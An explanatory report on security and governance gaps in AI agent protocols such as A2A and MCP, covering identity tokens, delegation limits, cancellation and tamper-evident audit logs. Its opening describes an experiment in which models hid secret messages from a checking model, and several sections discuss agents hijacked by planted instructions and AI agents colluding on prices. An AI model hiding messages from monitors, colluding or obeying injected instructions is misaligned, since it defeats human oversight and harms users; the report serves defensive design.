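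Agents can hide the meaning of the messages they exchange. In a 2024 experiment, one model had to pass a secret to another in text that a third model was checking. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time. The much older GPT-2 couldn't do it. These models are several generations old, and the trend suggests that newer ones would do better. Reading every message is therefore not a reliable way to detect collusion.

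Many agents also run on the same few AI models, so one hostile message may work on all of them. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models. A2A makes it harder to check whether agents use different models, because it hides which model each one runs on. A company that asks three agents for independent opinions may get all three from the same model.

### What the protocols cannot express

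Kang and Diponegoro (2026) asked in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* whether agent protocols let a group of agents make decisions under agreed rules. They drew six requirements from organizational theory, research on groups of agents, and business and legal standards. They checked for each one in the specifications of MCP, A2A, ANP, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. They gave a protocol two points for fully supporting a requirement, one for partial support and none if it was absent.

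| Requirement | What the protocol would have to define | Partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join, who can be removed, and their roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | How agents take turns, challenge claims and reply | ACP |
| Voting | Quorums, rounds and how votes settle a question | None |
| Dissent | How minority views stay in the record | None |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
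| Audit | A tamper-evident log that lets others replay the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully supported any requirement. Out of 12 possible points, ACP and ERC-8004 scored two each, MCP and A2A one each, and ANP none. ACP's score matters little because the project had already merged into A2A.

Kang and Diponegoro describe an example in which five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. One agent challenges a claim, all five cast sealed votes, and the question goes to a vice president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A can carry all of this as ordinary text, but the core protocol has no rule requiring software to reject a vote from an outsider or keep the losing opinion on record.

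The scores are low partly because of what the protocols are for. A company that delegates a route search, for example, doesn't need a vote. Votes also add little if all five agents run on the same model. Still, there is some evidence that rules for groups of agents work. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment in which public rules and sanctions cut collusion between AI models from 50% to 5.6%.

A2A's rating for human escalation looks too harsh, and "partial" would be fairer. The paper gives partial credit to a protocol that meets part of a requirement. A2A has a way to pause a task and ask for approval, but no rule on when an agent must do so.

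The two researchers conclude that governance needs a new layer above the existing protocols. They acknowledge that A2A's extensions could carry governance rules, but report that nobody had proposed any. The German IT company T-Systems lists a required A2A extension called "governed execution" in its documentation, but it belongs to that company's platform, and other companies' agents would have to add support for it.

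### Marking data and instructions

A2A has no field that separates data from instructions. Its labels for message parts describe only each part's form, and a hostile instruction could be in any part. A "data only" label would be easy to add, but the receiving model might still follow instructions in that part.

A client could instead use a message's direction to separate data from instructions. It sends requests and receives results, so its software could treat everything it receives as data. Questions from the other agent are an exception, because the client has to answer them without letting that agent give it new tasks. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that has to book a flight asks where the customer wants to fly from and to.

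The software around the model can enforce such a rule. In CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but can't use any tools. Planted text can still make a result wrong, but it can't add a step to the plan. This design works better for tasks whose steps are clear in advance than for open-ended research. A protocol could support such designs by recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record as agents pass the text along.

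### Pausing for a person

A2A's INPUT_REQUIRED and AUTH_REQUIRED states already let a remote agent pause a task, and AUTH_REQUIRED covers approvals as well as credentials. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until the request reaches someone who can decide. Ghumare explains that pausing a task doesn't authorize anything, and that a credential for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. MCP has a similar feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for input while a tool is running.

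Neither state guarantees that a person answers. *Advanced*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes how the client receives the question and runs a function the developer has written. The example function asks a person to type a reply, but a developer could write one that always returns yes.

The remote agent also decides when to pause for approval, and it may not pause if it has followed a hostile instruction. For risky actions, someone other than that agent therefore has to check that approval was given. A bank could refuse a payment above $1,000 unless the customer has confirmed it in the bank's own app, whatever the agents have told each other. People who have to approve fifty steps a day also tend to stop reading them, so too many requests can defeat the purpose.

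### Cancellation along a chain

A client can ask a remote agent to cancel a task, but under the specification success "is not guaranteed," because the task may already have ended or reached a stage where the agent can't stop it. The description of the cancel operation doesn't mention other agents to which the remote agent has delegated part of the work.

Suppose a travel agent's AI has asked a hotel company's agent to book a room, and the customer then cancels the trip. The first agent can mark its own task CANCELED while the hotel's agent still makes the booking. The customer can't cancel that booking directly, because A2A hides how an agent does its work, including which other agents it uses. A lack of updates doesn't prove that work has stopped either, because clients should expect none after a successful cancellation, according to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference page for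 the protocol.

A2A's core doesn't include cancellation that reaches every sub-agent, although the IETF participants who discussed sessions in July 2026 wanted to solve a similar problem. A standard could require each agent to pass a cancellation on to every agent it has delegated work to, and to report any work it couldn't stop. An offline agent would still miss the message, and a hostile one would ignore it. Short-lived permissions provide a backstop because they expire even if the cancellation never arrives.

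### Limits on spending and volume

A2A's core has no spending limit. A separate protocol handles payment authorization, and Ghumare says Google Cloud and PayPal are working on it. Anbiaee and colleagues also found no limit on the volume of messages, so an attacker could flood an agent with requests. A2A runs on HTTP, which lets a server answer "too many requests," but A2A doesn't specify when an agent should send that response.

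Limits help against accidents as well as attacks. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices and accidentally drove the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. A price ceiling on either program would have ended the spiral.

A spending limit has to cover the whole chain of agents. Suppose a customer allows $300, and the first agent hires five others and gives each of them a $300 limit. If each of those hires five more with the same limit, those 25 agents can together spend $7,500, even though no agent has passed on a higher limit than it received. The agents would have to divide the budget, or a payment service would have to keep one running total for the task.

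A counter like the one in every internet packet could stop agents from delegating in circles. Each router reduces the packet's counter by one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The internet's designers included this from the start because routing mistakes can send packets around in loops. A2A's core has no equivalent for delegation.

### Risk classes

Shippers must assign dangerous goods to one of nine classes, such as explosives or flammable liquids. A similar scheme for agents could separate tasks that only read public information from those that read private data, spend money, delete records or operate machinery. Each class could have its own rules for approval and spending. These rules would define when to escalate a task to a human, which Kang and Diponegoro found missing.

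A2A has no such classes. It describes an agent's skills with names, descriptions, tags and examples, but has no standard way to state what harm they could do. MCP has a simple version, in which a server can attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive, which is the safer assumption.

The hints come from the tool's provider, and under MCP, clients should not rely on them unless they trust the server. As with mislabeled batteries, companies can gain from false declarations, because a company whose agent is in a high-risk class might lose customers to a competitor that understates its agent's risk. A class would therefore need a penalty for false declarations, imposed by contract or law.

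Tools that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together, like chemicals that react with each other. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out, because instructions planted in the text can then make the agent leak the data. A useful scheme would have to classify the combination of tools an agent has, not just each tool.

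### When the model obeys anyway

None of these features stops a model from obeying a hostile message. Training makes obedience less likely, but attackers can keep trying. If a model followed one hostile message in 1,000, an attacker who sent 1,000 different ones would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

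A standard can still limit the damage a hijacked agent does. An agent that can spend at most $300 and has to ask before deleting anything is much less dangerous than one with full access to a company's accounts. These limits work only if something outside the agent enforces them, such as the bank or the database, because a hijacked agent can ignore its own rules. The protocol should carry the limits in a form that every party along the chain can read and enforce.

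Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* attributes A2A's risks to how companies implement and use it, which would make protection mainly their job. That is partly true, since no specification can force a company to set a sensible spending limit. But the history of email suggests that many companies will leave optional protections off. Default limits that companies have to raise deliberately would protect more people.

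Such limits do little to prevent collusion. Each German gas station was free to set its own price, and agents could similarly learn to keep prices high without exceeding a budget or skipping an approval.

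## How can an agent prove who it is and whose authority it acts under?

An agent can already prove that it holds a particular secret key, and it can present a signed grant listing what it may do. Websites and company networks have used both kinds of proof for years. Agent protocols still lack an agreed way to carry these proofs through a chain of agents from different companies.

Asking who an agent is means asking which program it is, who is responsible for any damage it does, and what someone has allowed it to do. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a hotel company's genuine booking agent may try to charge a customer who never approved the booking, and a thief may run an exact copy of a bank's agent on another computer.

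Many agents avoid all three questions by logging in as their user. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains login standards, described examples to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants read email and files with partners' logins, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The systems then record the agent's actions as the person's. The response's top recommendation is to give agents separate identities.

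### What a signed Agent Card proves

The signature on an Agent Card works like a DKIM signature on an email. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, as long as the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithm are true. A container number, by contrast, contains no secret, so anyone can copy it.

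A company signs an A2A Agent Card as follows:

1. Its software puts the card into a fixed form, with the fields in a set order and no stray spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
2. The software signs those bytes with the company's private key.
3. It adds the signature to the card, along with the name of the algorithm and an identifier for the key.
4. A client that fetches the card looks up the public key and checks the signature.

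The signature check fails if anyone has changed the card since the company signed it. But the client also has to know whose key it is using. If it takes the key from a web address in the card, an attacker can sign a fake card and link to their own key. The client therefore needs a rule, such as requiring a hotel company's key to come from that company's own domain. An attacker could still get past this rule with a lookalike domain, as attackers do with email.

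A signed card therefore helps to show who is responsible for an agent. It doesn't show which program is running, because the provider writes the description and can replace the code or the AI model without changing the card. It also doesn't show what anyone has allowed the agent to do, since the skills on the card are only services the agent offers. The card describes only the remote agent, so a client that sends a task has to prove its identity in another way.

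### Access tokens and token exchange

An agent usually shows that it has permission with an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts instead of a password. The most common standard for issuing tokens is OAuth 2.0, which MCP also uses. Suppose an AI travel agent needs to read a customer's calendar. It sends the customer to the calendar company's login page, where the customer logs in and approves read access without showing the agent the password. The company then gives the agent a token that works only for reading that calendar and expires after a limited time.

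Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that bearer tokens don't prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. With an extension called Demonstrated Proof of Possession (DPoP), the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key and the agent signs each request with its private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

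An agent that passes work on can use token exchange, an OAuth extension published in 2020. It sends its token to the server that issues tokens and asks for a new one suited to the next step. The new token can name the customer, the agent now acting for the customer, and the earlier agents in the chain. But under the standard, services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request. The standard also lets the issuing server decide how much authority the new token carries, so it does not guarantee attenuation, the rule that each step may pass on no more authority than it received. According to NIST, a newer proposal called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the details of the original permission along the chain so that authority narrows as agents pass it on.

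### Workload identities

A token shows what an agent may do, but the server that issues it must first identify the agent. Companies face the same problem with ordinary programs, and many solve it with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each running program a name and a certificate.

An administrator first registers a naming rule. For example, a program that comes from a certain code package and runs under a certain account gets the name `spiffe://hotel.example/booking`. When the program starts, software on the same machine queries the operating system or cloud platform to find out what is running. If the program matches the rule, the software issues it a certificate with that name, often valid for about an hour, and renews the certificate automatically, so nobody has to store a password in a file.

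SPIFFE works best inside one organization. Another company can check the certificate only if it has decided to trust the authority at hotel.example that issued it. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing ways to use such identities across separate systems. NIST lists this work among the emerging standards that agents could build on.

### Decentralized identifiers

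The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralized identifier, which points to a file of public keys. ANP's version uses web domains, so `did:wba:hotel.example:booking` points to a file on hotel.example. When the agent contacts a service, it signs the request, including the time and a random number. The service fetches the file and checks the signature, so the agent doesn't need an account there.

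The scheme still depends on the domain, because whoever controls hotel.example can put a different key in the file unless the identifier contains a fingerprint of the key. Anyone can register a domain and create an identifier, so a valid signature may show only that this is the same agent as last time.

Each method answers a different part of the problem:

| Method | Which program? | Who answers for it? | What may it do? |
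|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Only the provider's description | Holder of the signing key | Not covered |
| OAuth access token | The name under which the agent registered | The user who approved the access | Permitted actions, service and time limit |
| SPIFFE certificate | A program that matches registered facts | Organization that runs the system | Not covered |
| Decentralized identifier | Not covered | Holder of the key, who may be anonymous | Not covered |

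A company can combine these standards, for instance by using a SPIFFE certificate to request an OAuth token, but no combination determines whose signatures a service should accept. The OpenID Foundation group attributes many of the risks to this gap, which companies now fill with manually maintained lists of approved partners. It recommends a system in which recognized authorities vouch for other issuers by publishing signed statements. When a check fails, a service should refuse the request rather than fall back on old keys or manual settings.

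### Passing on a $500 budget

Suppose a customer lets a travel agent spend up to $500 on a trip. The travel agent delegates the room to a hotel agent, which delegates the charge to a payment agent. To keep the example simple, assume that all three agents have registered with the customer's bank, and that the bank issues every token through token exchange. The three tokens could look like this:

| Field | Travel agent's token | Hotel agent's token | Payment agent's token |
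|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Current agent | Travel agent | Hotel agent | Payment agent |
| Earlier agents | None | Travel agent | Travel agent, hotel agent |
| Allowed actions | Search, book, pay | Book, pay | Pay |
| Allowed payees | Any travel company | Harbor Hotel | Harbor Hotel |
| Spending limit | $500 | $300 | $280 |
| Issued | 12:00 | 12:04 | 12:06 |
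| Expires | 12:10 | 12:10 | 12:10 |

Before issuing a new token, the bank compares it with the one the agent presented. Under attenuation, the new token can allow only actions and payees that the old one allows, and it can't have a higher limit or a later expiry time. If the hotel agent asked for a token with a limit of $350, the bank would refuse because the hotel agent's own limit is $300.

When the payment agent asks to charge $280, the bank checks its own signature on the token, the expiry time, the payee and the amount. It also checks that the payment agent signed the request with the right key. These checks don't prevent a second charge, because nothing in the token changes when an agent uses it. Two charges of $280 come to $560, more than the customer's whole budget, so the bank also has to keep a running total.

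Some newer tokens, such as Biscuit, let an agent pass on part of its authority without contacting the issuer. The agent adds a signed restriction, such as "Harbor Hotel only", to a copy of its token and passes the copy on. The next agent can add more restrictions but can't remove any without breaking the signatures. This suits agents that can't always reach the issuer, but the issuer has no record of the copies.

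### How long can the last agent still pay?

At 12:07 the customer changes their mind and revokes the travel agent's permission. How long the payment agent can keep paying depends on the bank's rules:

| Rule | Last possible payment | Time after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank checks the customer's permission at every payment | 12:07 | None |
| No token outlives the one before it | 12:10 | 3 minutes |
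| Every token lasts ten minutes, and the bank checks the customer's permission before issuing one | 12:16 | 9 minutes |
| Every token lasts ten minutes, and the bank checks only the token presented | 12:30 | 23 minutes |

In the last case, the travel agent could get a new token for the hotel agent just before 12:10, and the hotel agent could get one for the payment agent just before 12:20. The payment agent's token would work until 12:30. A chain of n tokens that each last L minutes can allow access for up to n × L minutes after the first is issued, or 3 × 10 = 30 minutes here. If the bank also let agents renew a token, access might never end.

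Checking at every payment is the safest rule, and it is easy in this example because the bank both issues the tokens and makes the payments. It is harder when another company's service accepts the token, because that service has to contact the issuer each time and stops working whenever it can't. A sensible compromise is to check with the issuer for payments and deletions, and to rely on short expiry times for harmless requests such as reading room rates.

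Short expiry times also limit the damage a stolen token can do. The OpenID Foundation group recommends tokens that last minutes for most agent tasks, but its members have seen companies store tokens valid for four months. Short-lived tokens need frequent renewal, and an agent that works around the clock would need 144 ten-minute tokens a day. Revoking a token also can't recover money already paid or cancel the room booking.

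### InterSAGE, a proposal that combines the pieces

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a trust layer that A2A, MCP and other protocols could use without changing their message formats. Each agent gets an identity card, a different thing from A2A's Agent Card, which a registry signs after checking four facts:

| Fact | How the registry checks it |
|---|---|
| Developer | The developer has enrolled a signing key |
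| Code | A fingerprint of the agent's code package matches |
| Operator | The person who runs the agent has logged in, for example through Google or GitHub |
| Context | The registry records the organization, environment and region |

The card contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the full set of permissions it may ever use. A separate program, the kernel, holds the private key, so a hijacked agent can ask for signatures but can't copy the key.

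When two agents meet, their kernels check each other's cards and open a session. The permissions in that session are

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where S(A) and S(B) are the permissions on the two cards and S(policy) is what the responding agent's own rules allow. The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it is in all the sets. Suppose the travel agent may search, book and pay, the hotel agent may book, pay and issue refunds, and the hotel agent's rules allow outsiders only to book. The session then allows only booking.

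An agent can also create a child agent with its own card. The child can't outlive its parent or have permissions the parent lacks, and the chain of descendants has a fixed maximum length. Revoking the parent's card invalidates the cards of all its descendants, but this takes effect immediately only at services that check with the registry each time. A service that relies on a saved copy of a card has to wait for a notice.

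Child agents must stay in the parent's organization, so the travel agent could not create the hotel agent in the example. The two would need a session instead, and the travel agent would need permission to pay before it could ask another agent to pay. This requirement stops an agent from gaining permissions by delegating to one that has more, but it also means the agent closest to the customer must hold every permission its helpers need. The design also has no rule for dividing a budget among agents.

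Zou and colleagues report no tests of InterSAGE, leaving formal proofs, speed measurements and simulated attacks to later work. They compare it with three other designs in four failures, such as a stolen operator login or a rewritten log, and rate it as holding up fully in three and partly in the stolen-login case. They chose the failures themselves and based the ratings on argument.

The procedure for opening a session shows why tests matter. Each kernel signs a random number that it picked itself. In an ordinary challenge, each side signs the other's number to prove that it is answering now. Under the procedure as written, an attacker might record one agent's number and signature and replay them to another agent. The two kernels then calculate a shared secret from the numbers and signatures they exchanged, so anyone who saw both messages could calculate it too, unless another layer, such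 as TLS, encrypted them. Both problems look easy to fix, but the design should have a formal check before anyone relies on it.

Even after a fix, the whole system would depend on the registry's main key, whose theft Zou and colleagues call catastrophic. An agent that follows a hostile instruction could also still misuse the permissions it has. A fingerprint of the code doesn't reveal such misuse, and it doesn't necessarily cover the agent's instructions or an AI model that runs on another company's servers.

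### What NIST has done

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 by asking companies how to identify agents, manage their keys, and give an agent only the authority it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It published these questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

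The proposed project would build working examples with commercial products and publish a guide. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, but not A2A. The first phase covers only agents that an organization uses internally, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The hotel booking above would therefore fall outside the first phase.

In the August post, NIST drew on those responses to describe five common practices that weaken security:

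| Practice | What NIST suggests instead |
|---|---|
| Giving an agent a person's login | A separate identity for the agent, tied to the user or system that operates it |
| Long-lived keys and tokens | Short-lived tokens that only one service accepts |
| Broad access | Narrow permissions that match the task |
| Running an agent under the user's own computer account | A sandbox or other restricted environment |
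| Asking the user to approve everything | Fewer requests, for example by approving a plan of actions in advance |

Most of this is standard advice for any software. The post treats consumer agents as the harder case, because a company has little control over an agent that a customer brings and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer. The post predicts that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

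In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series, followed on October 27. The government has not solved the problem for its own agents either. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

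### Privacy and small developers

Proof of identity can expose users. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a clinic and an insurer, the three can combine their records about its owner. InterSAGE currently reveals everything on an agent's card to the agent it contacts. Zou and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove one fact, such as its permission to book rooms, without revealing the rest. Using a separate identifier for each service would also make records harder to link.

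Identity checks can also shut out small or anonymous developers. InterSAGE lets an agent accept requests only from a list of trusted developers, and companies in a hurry would probably list only large firms. People who run small mail servers already struggle to get messages accepted by Gmail. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity verification, wants every agent action to be traceable to a verified person or organization. That would suit large payments but would be excessive for checking a train timetable.

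Refusing to identify agents wouldn't necessarily protect privacy. Many people now share their passwords with agents, which exposes far more than a token with limited permissions would. A standard could require more proof as the stakes rise, from none for public information, to a key that shows the agent is the same one as before, to a verified owner for large payments. Website certificates are an encouraging precedent. They used to cost money, but since 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt has issued them free and automatically to anyone who controls a domain, without requiring a legal name.

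### When a signature algorithm fails

Every method above fails if an attacker can forge signatures, because the attacker could then produce Agent Cards, tokens and identity cards that pass every check. Revoking one token or card wouldn't help, because the attacker could make another.

A large enough quantum computer could forge the Ed25519 signatures that InterSAGE uses, because it could work out the private key from the public one. NIST has therefore published standards for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

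If a standard allowed only one algorithm and that algorithm proved insecure, users would be exposed until a new version came out. Replacing an algorithm can take years. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a hash function used in website certificates, but the major browsers didn't stop accepting those certificates until 2017.

Agent Cards are fairly well prepared for a change of signature algorithm. Each signature names its algorithm, and a card can carry several signatures, so a company can add a new kind while older clients still check the old one. But clients also need a date after which they stop accepting the old kind. Otherwise an attacker who can forge old signatures can leave out the new one, and clients will still accept the card.

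Clients also must not let a message determine how they check it. In 2015 a security researcher showed that some software accepted tokens whose algorithm field was set to "none", meaning they had no signature. An attacker could therefore write any permission into a token. The client has to keep its own list of acceptable algorithms and reject all others.

Replacement algorithms can also produce much larger signatures. Zou and colleagues describe post-quantum algorithms such as ML-DSA as drop-in replacements for Ed25519, but an Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, while one common version of ML-DSA takes 3,309. A token that carries a signature for each of three agents would need 9,927 bytes for the signatures alone, or about 13,200 characters when encoded as text. Agents usually put tokens in request headers, and many web servers reject a header longer than about 8,000 characters. With token exchange,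 the final token would fit because it needs only the issuer's signature.

Keys that certify other keys should be replaced first. A registry's main key may stay in use for years, and every client that trusts the registry needs the new key before the switch. A weak signature on a ten-minute token is less urgent because the token soon expires.

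## What records would let someone trace what agents did?

To trace what agents did, an outsider would need an audit trail, a record of every step and the authority behind it. Companies can already record most of what their own agents do, but they have no agreed way to join those records. A log that one company keeps alone is also weak evidence in a dispute with another.

### The bill of lading

When a shipping line takes charge of cargo, it issues a bill of lading. The bill names the shipper and the ports, describes the goods, and lists the container number and usually the seal number. It is a receipt and evidence of the contract, and often whoever holds the original can claim the goods. If the owner sells the cargo during the voyage, an endorsement on the bill records the transfer. When the container passes between a terminal and a trucker, a separate receipt records its condition and the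 time of the handover.

The carrier also separates what it checked from what the shipper told it. It notes any damage it can see on the outside of a container, but it usually writes "said to contain" before the description of the goods. Agents' records need the same distinction. A travel agent's log can show that a hotel's agent reported a booking, but only the hotel knows whether the booking exists.

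An equivalent for agents would have to answer these questions at every handover:

| Question | What the record must hold | What A2A's core provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person at the start of the chain and the agent making this request | A login, which may identify only the calling agent |
| Who acted? | The agent, its version, its AI model and the company responsible | Name, version and provider on the Agent Card, but not the model |
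| On what authority? | The grant and its limits at that moment | No field for it, since tokens travel separately |
| What did each side send? | The request, the replies and the result | Messages and artifacts, though the remote agent may limit the history it returns |
| When? | The time of each step | The time of the latest change of state |

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a similar chain with one entry per handoff between agents. They also distinguish a recommendation, a decision and its execution, which matters when, for example, an agent recommends a refund and a clerk pays it.

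### Task identifiers stop at each company

An A2A task has its own identifier and a context identifier, which groups related tasks. The remote agent creates the task identifier, so each step in a delegation chain gets a new one. Suppose a hotel's agent labels a travel agent's request H-41. It then asks a payment agent to charge the customer, and the payment agent labels that request P-77. The travel agent has only H-41 and the payment agent has only P-77, so only the hotel's agent can link the two requests.

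*Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, documentation from the integration software vendor MuleSoft, describes how an agent that passes work on keeps a table matching the identifiers it shares with its client to those it shares with the next agent. The original client never sees the second set.

That table may not last, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents delete finished tasks and set their own expiry rules for contexts. It also discourages clients from supplying their own context identifier unless they know how the remote agent will treat it, so a customer can't count on labeling the whole chain with one identifier.

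### Trace identifiers

Engineers solved a version of this problem inside companies, where one click on a website can involve dozens of programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for monitoring software, gives each request a random trace identifier. Every program that handles the request passes the identifier on and records when its step started and ended, and which step called it. All the programs send their records to one store, where an engineer can search for the identifier and see the whole request as a tree of steps.

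Agent protocols can carry these identifiers. The A2A project's 2025 guidance recommends, but doesn't require, passing them in web headers and logging them with task identifiers. Ghumare reports that OpenTelemetry is an optional extra in A2A's official toolkits and lists observability among the gaps that developers complain about. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal documents where to put the identifiers in a message, and some toolkits already put them there.

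The method fails between companies. The receiving company may drop the identifier and start a new trace, because it has no reason to trust an identifier from an unknown sender. If it does keep the identifier, its records still go into its own store, which the other company can't search. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces, so the step that matters may be missing. According to the IETF's draft minutes, Brian Trammell said at the July 2026 meeting on agent protocols that trace identifiers work in closed environments but not open ones.

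A company's software can also create a second identifier, called a correlation identifier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this because the identifier can survive a boundary where the tracing system starts over. But every company in the chain still has to pass it on. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match records by time and content, which *ExecWeave* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, treats as weaker evidence. For example, a $280 charge two minutes after a booking probably belongs to that booking, unless the hotel made several charges of that size.

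Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that gets around the separate stores by returning the trace with the answer. The remote agent lists the tools and agents it called, and if those agents also support the extension, their traces appear inside its own. The client can then examine much more, but this conflicts with A2A's principle that agents needn't reveal how they work. A company that considers its methods a trade secret can leave the extension out.

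These tools also don't record who was responsible. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI, still experimental in spring 2026, can record what happened inside an agent but not which business policy applied to it.

### One company's log is weak proof for another

Shared identifiers alone would not settle disputes. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) gives the example of a company whose agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a valid login and a request, but not what the employee asked for or whether a planted instruction changed the task on the way. The company can offer its log, but the provider doubts the company's account, and the company controls the log.

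*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that record agents' work, found that the descriptions of these systems did not show any protection against tampering. Without such protection, whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. According to the survey, such a log is adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read it, but not for an audit.

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies whose agents meet under common rules share a way to identify agents and a log that reveals tampering. They also recommend that each company sign the records of its own agents. The signature commits the company to its account, so it can't quietly offer a different one later, but it doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened.

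### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as software that ranks job applicants, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is August 2, 2028.

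For most of these systems, the Act states what logs are for, like spotting risks, but doesn't list what they must contain. But for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, it requires logs to include the times of use, the database searched and the people who verified a match.

Companies must keep only the logs under their control. If an employer's ranking agent asks another company's agent to check applicants' qualifications, the logging rules don't require the two agents to use a common identifier. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, so the provider could demand the second company's records by contract. These duties don't cover ordinary tasks such as booking a hotel.

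### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. Someone used a false certificate for Google's domains to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. The attack became known in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

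Investigators couldn't be sure they had found every false certificate, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder had controlled.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. Companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, which return signed receipts, and the major browsers reject certificates without these receipts. An intruder can still trick an issuer into creating a false certificate for a bank, but the bank can find it by checking the logs for certificates it never requested.

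The logs use a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short value of fixed length. The one in Certificate Transparency, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A log with eight entries works as follows:

1. The log hashes each entry, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair, so h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), where ‖ means "joined to". This gives four hashes.
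3. It repeats the step to get two hashes, h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and then one, the root. The log signs and publishes the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. Anyone who has entry 3 can then calculate:

h₃ = H(entry 3)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. This inclusion proof took three hashes for eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log with 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) therefore needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Sending the hash of every entry instead would take about 34 gigabytes.

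A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. But the operator could show one root to a customer and a different one to an auditor, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive. For this reason, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which builds a tamper-evident log for decisions about AI actions, describes its log as local evidence. A company that never publishes its roots can change an entry and rebuild the whole tree.

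### Logging agents' work the same way

*Right to History* (2026) applies this kind of log to what agents do on a computer. It also cites an earlier system whose proofs took 3 kilobytes for 80 million events, so proof size is unlikely to be an obstacle.

Suppose the travel agent and the hotel agent each log a hash of the message in which they agreed on $280. If the hotel later claims that the price was $300, it can't produce a message with that price that matches the hash it logged. The log shows that the record existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since.

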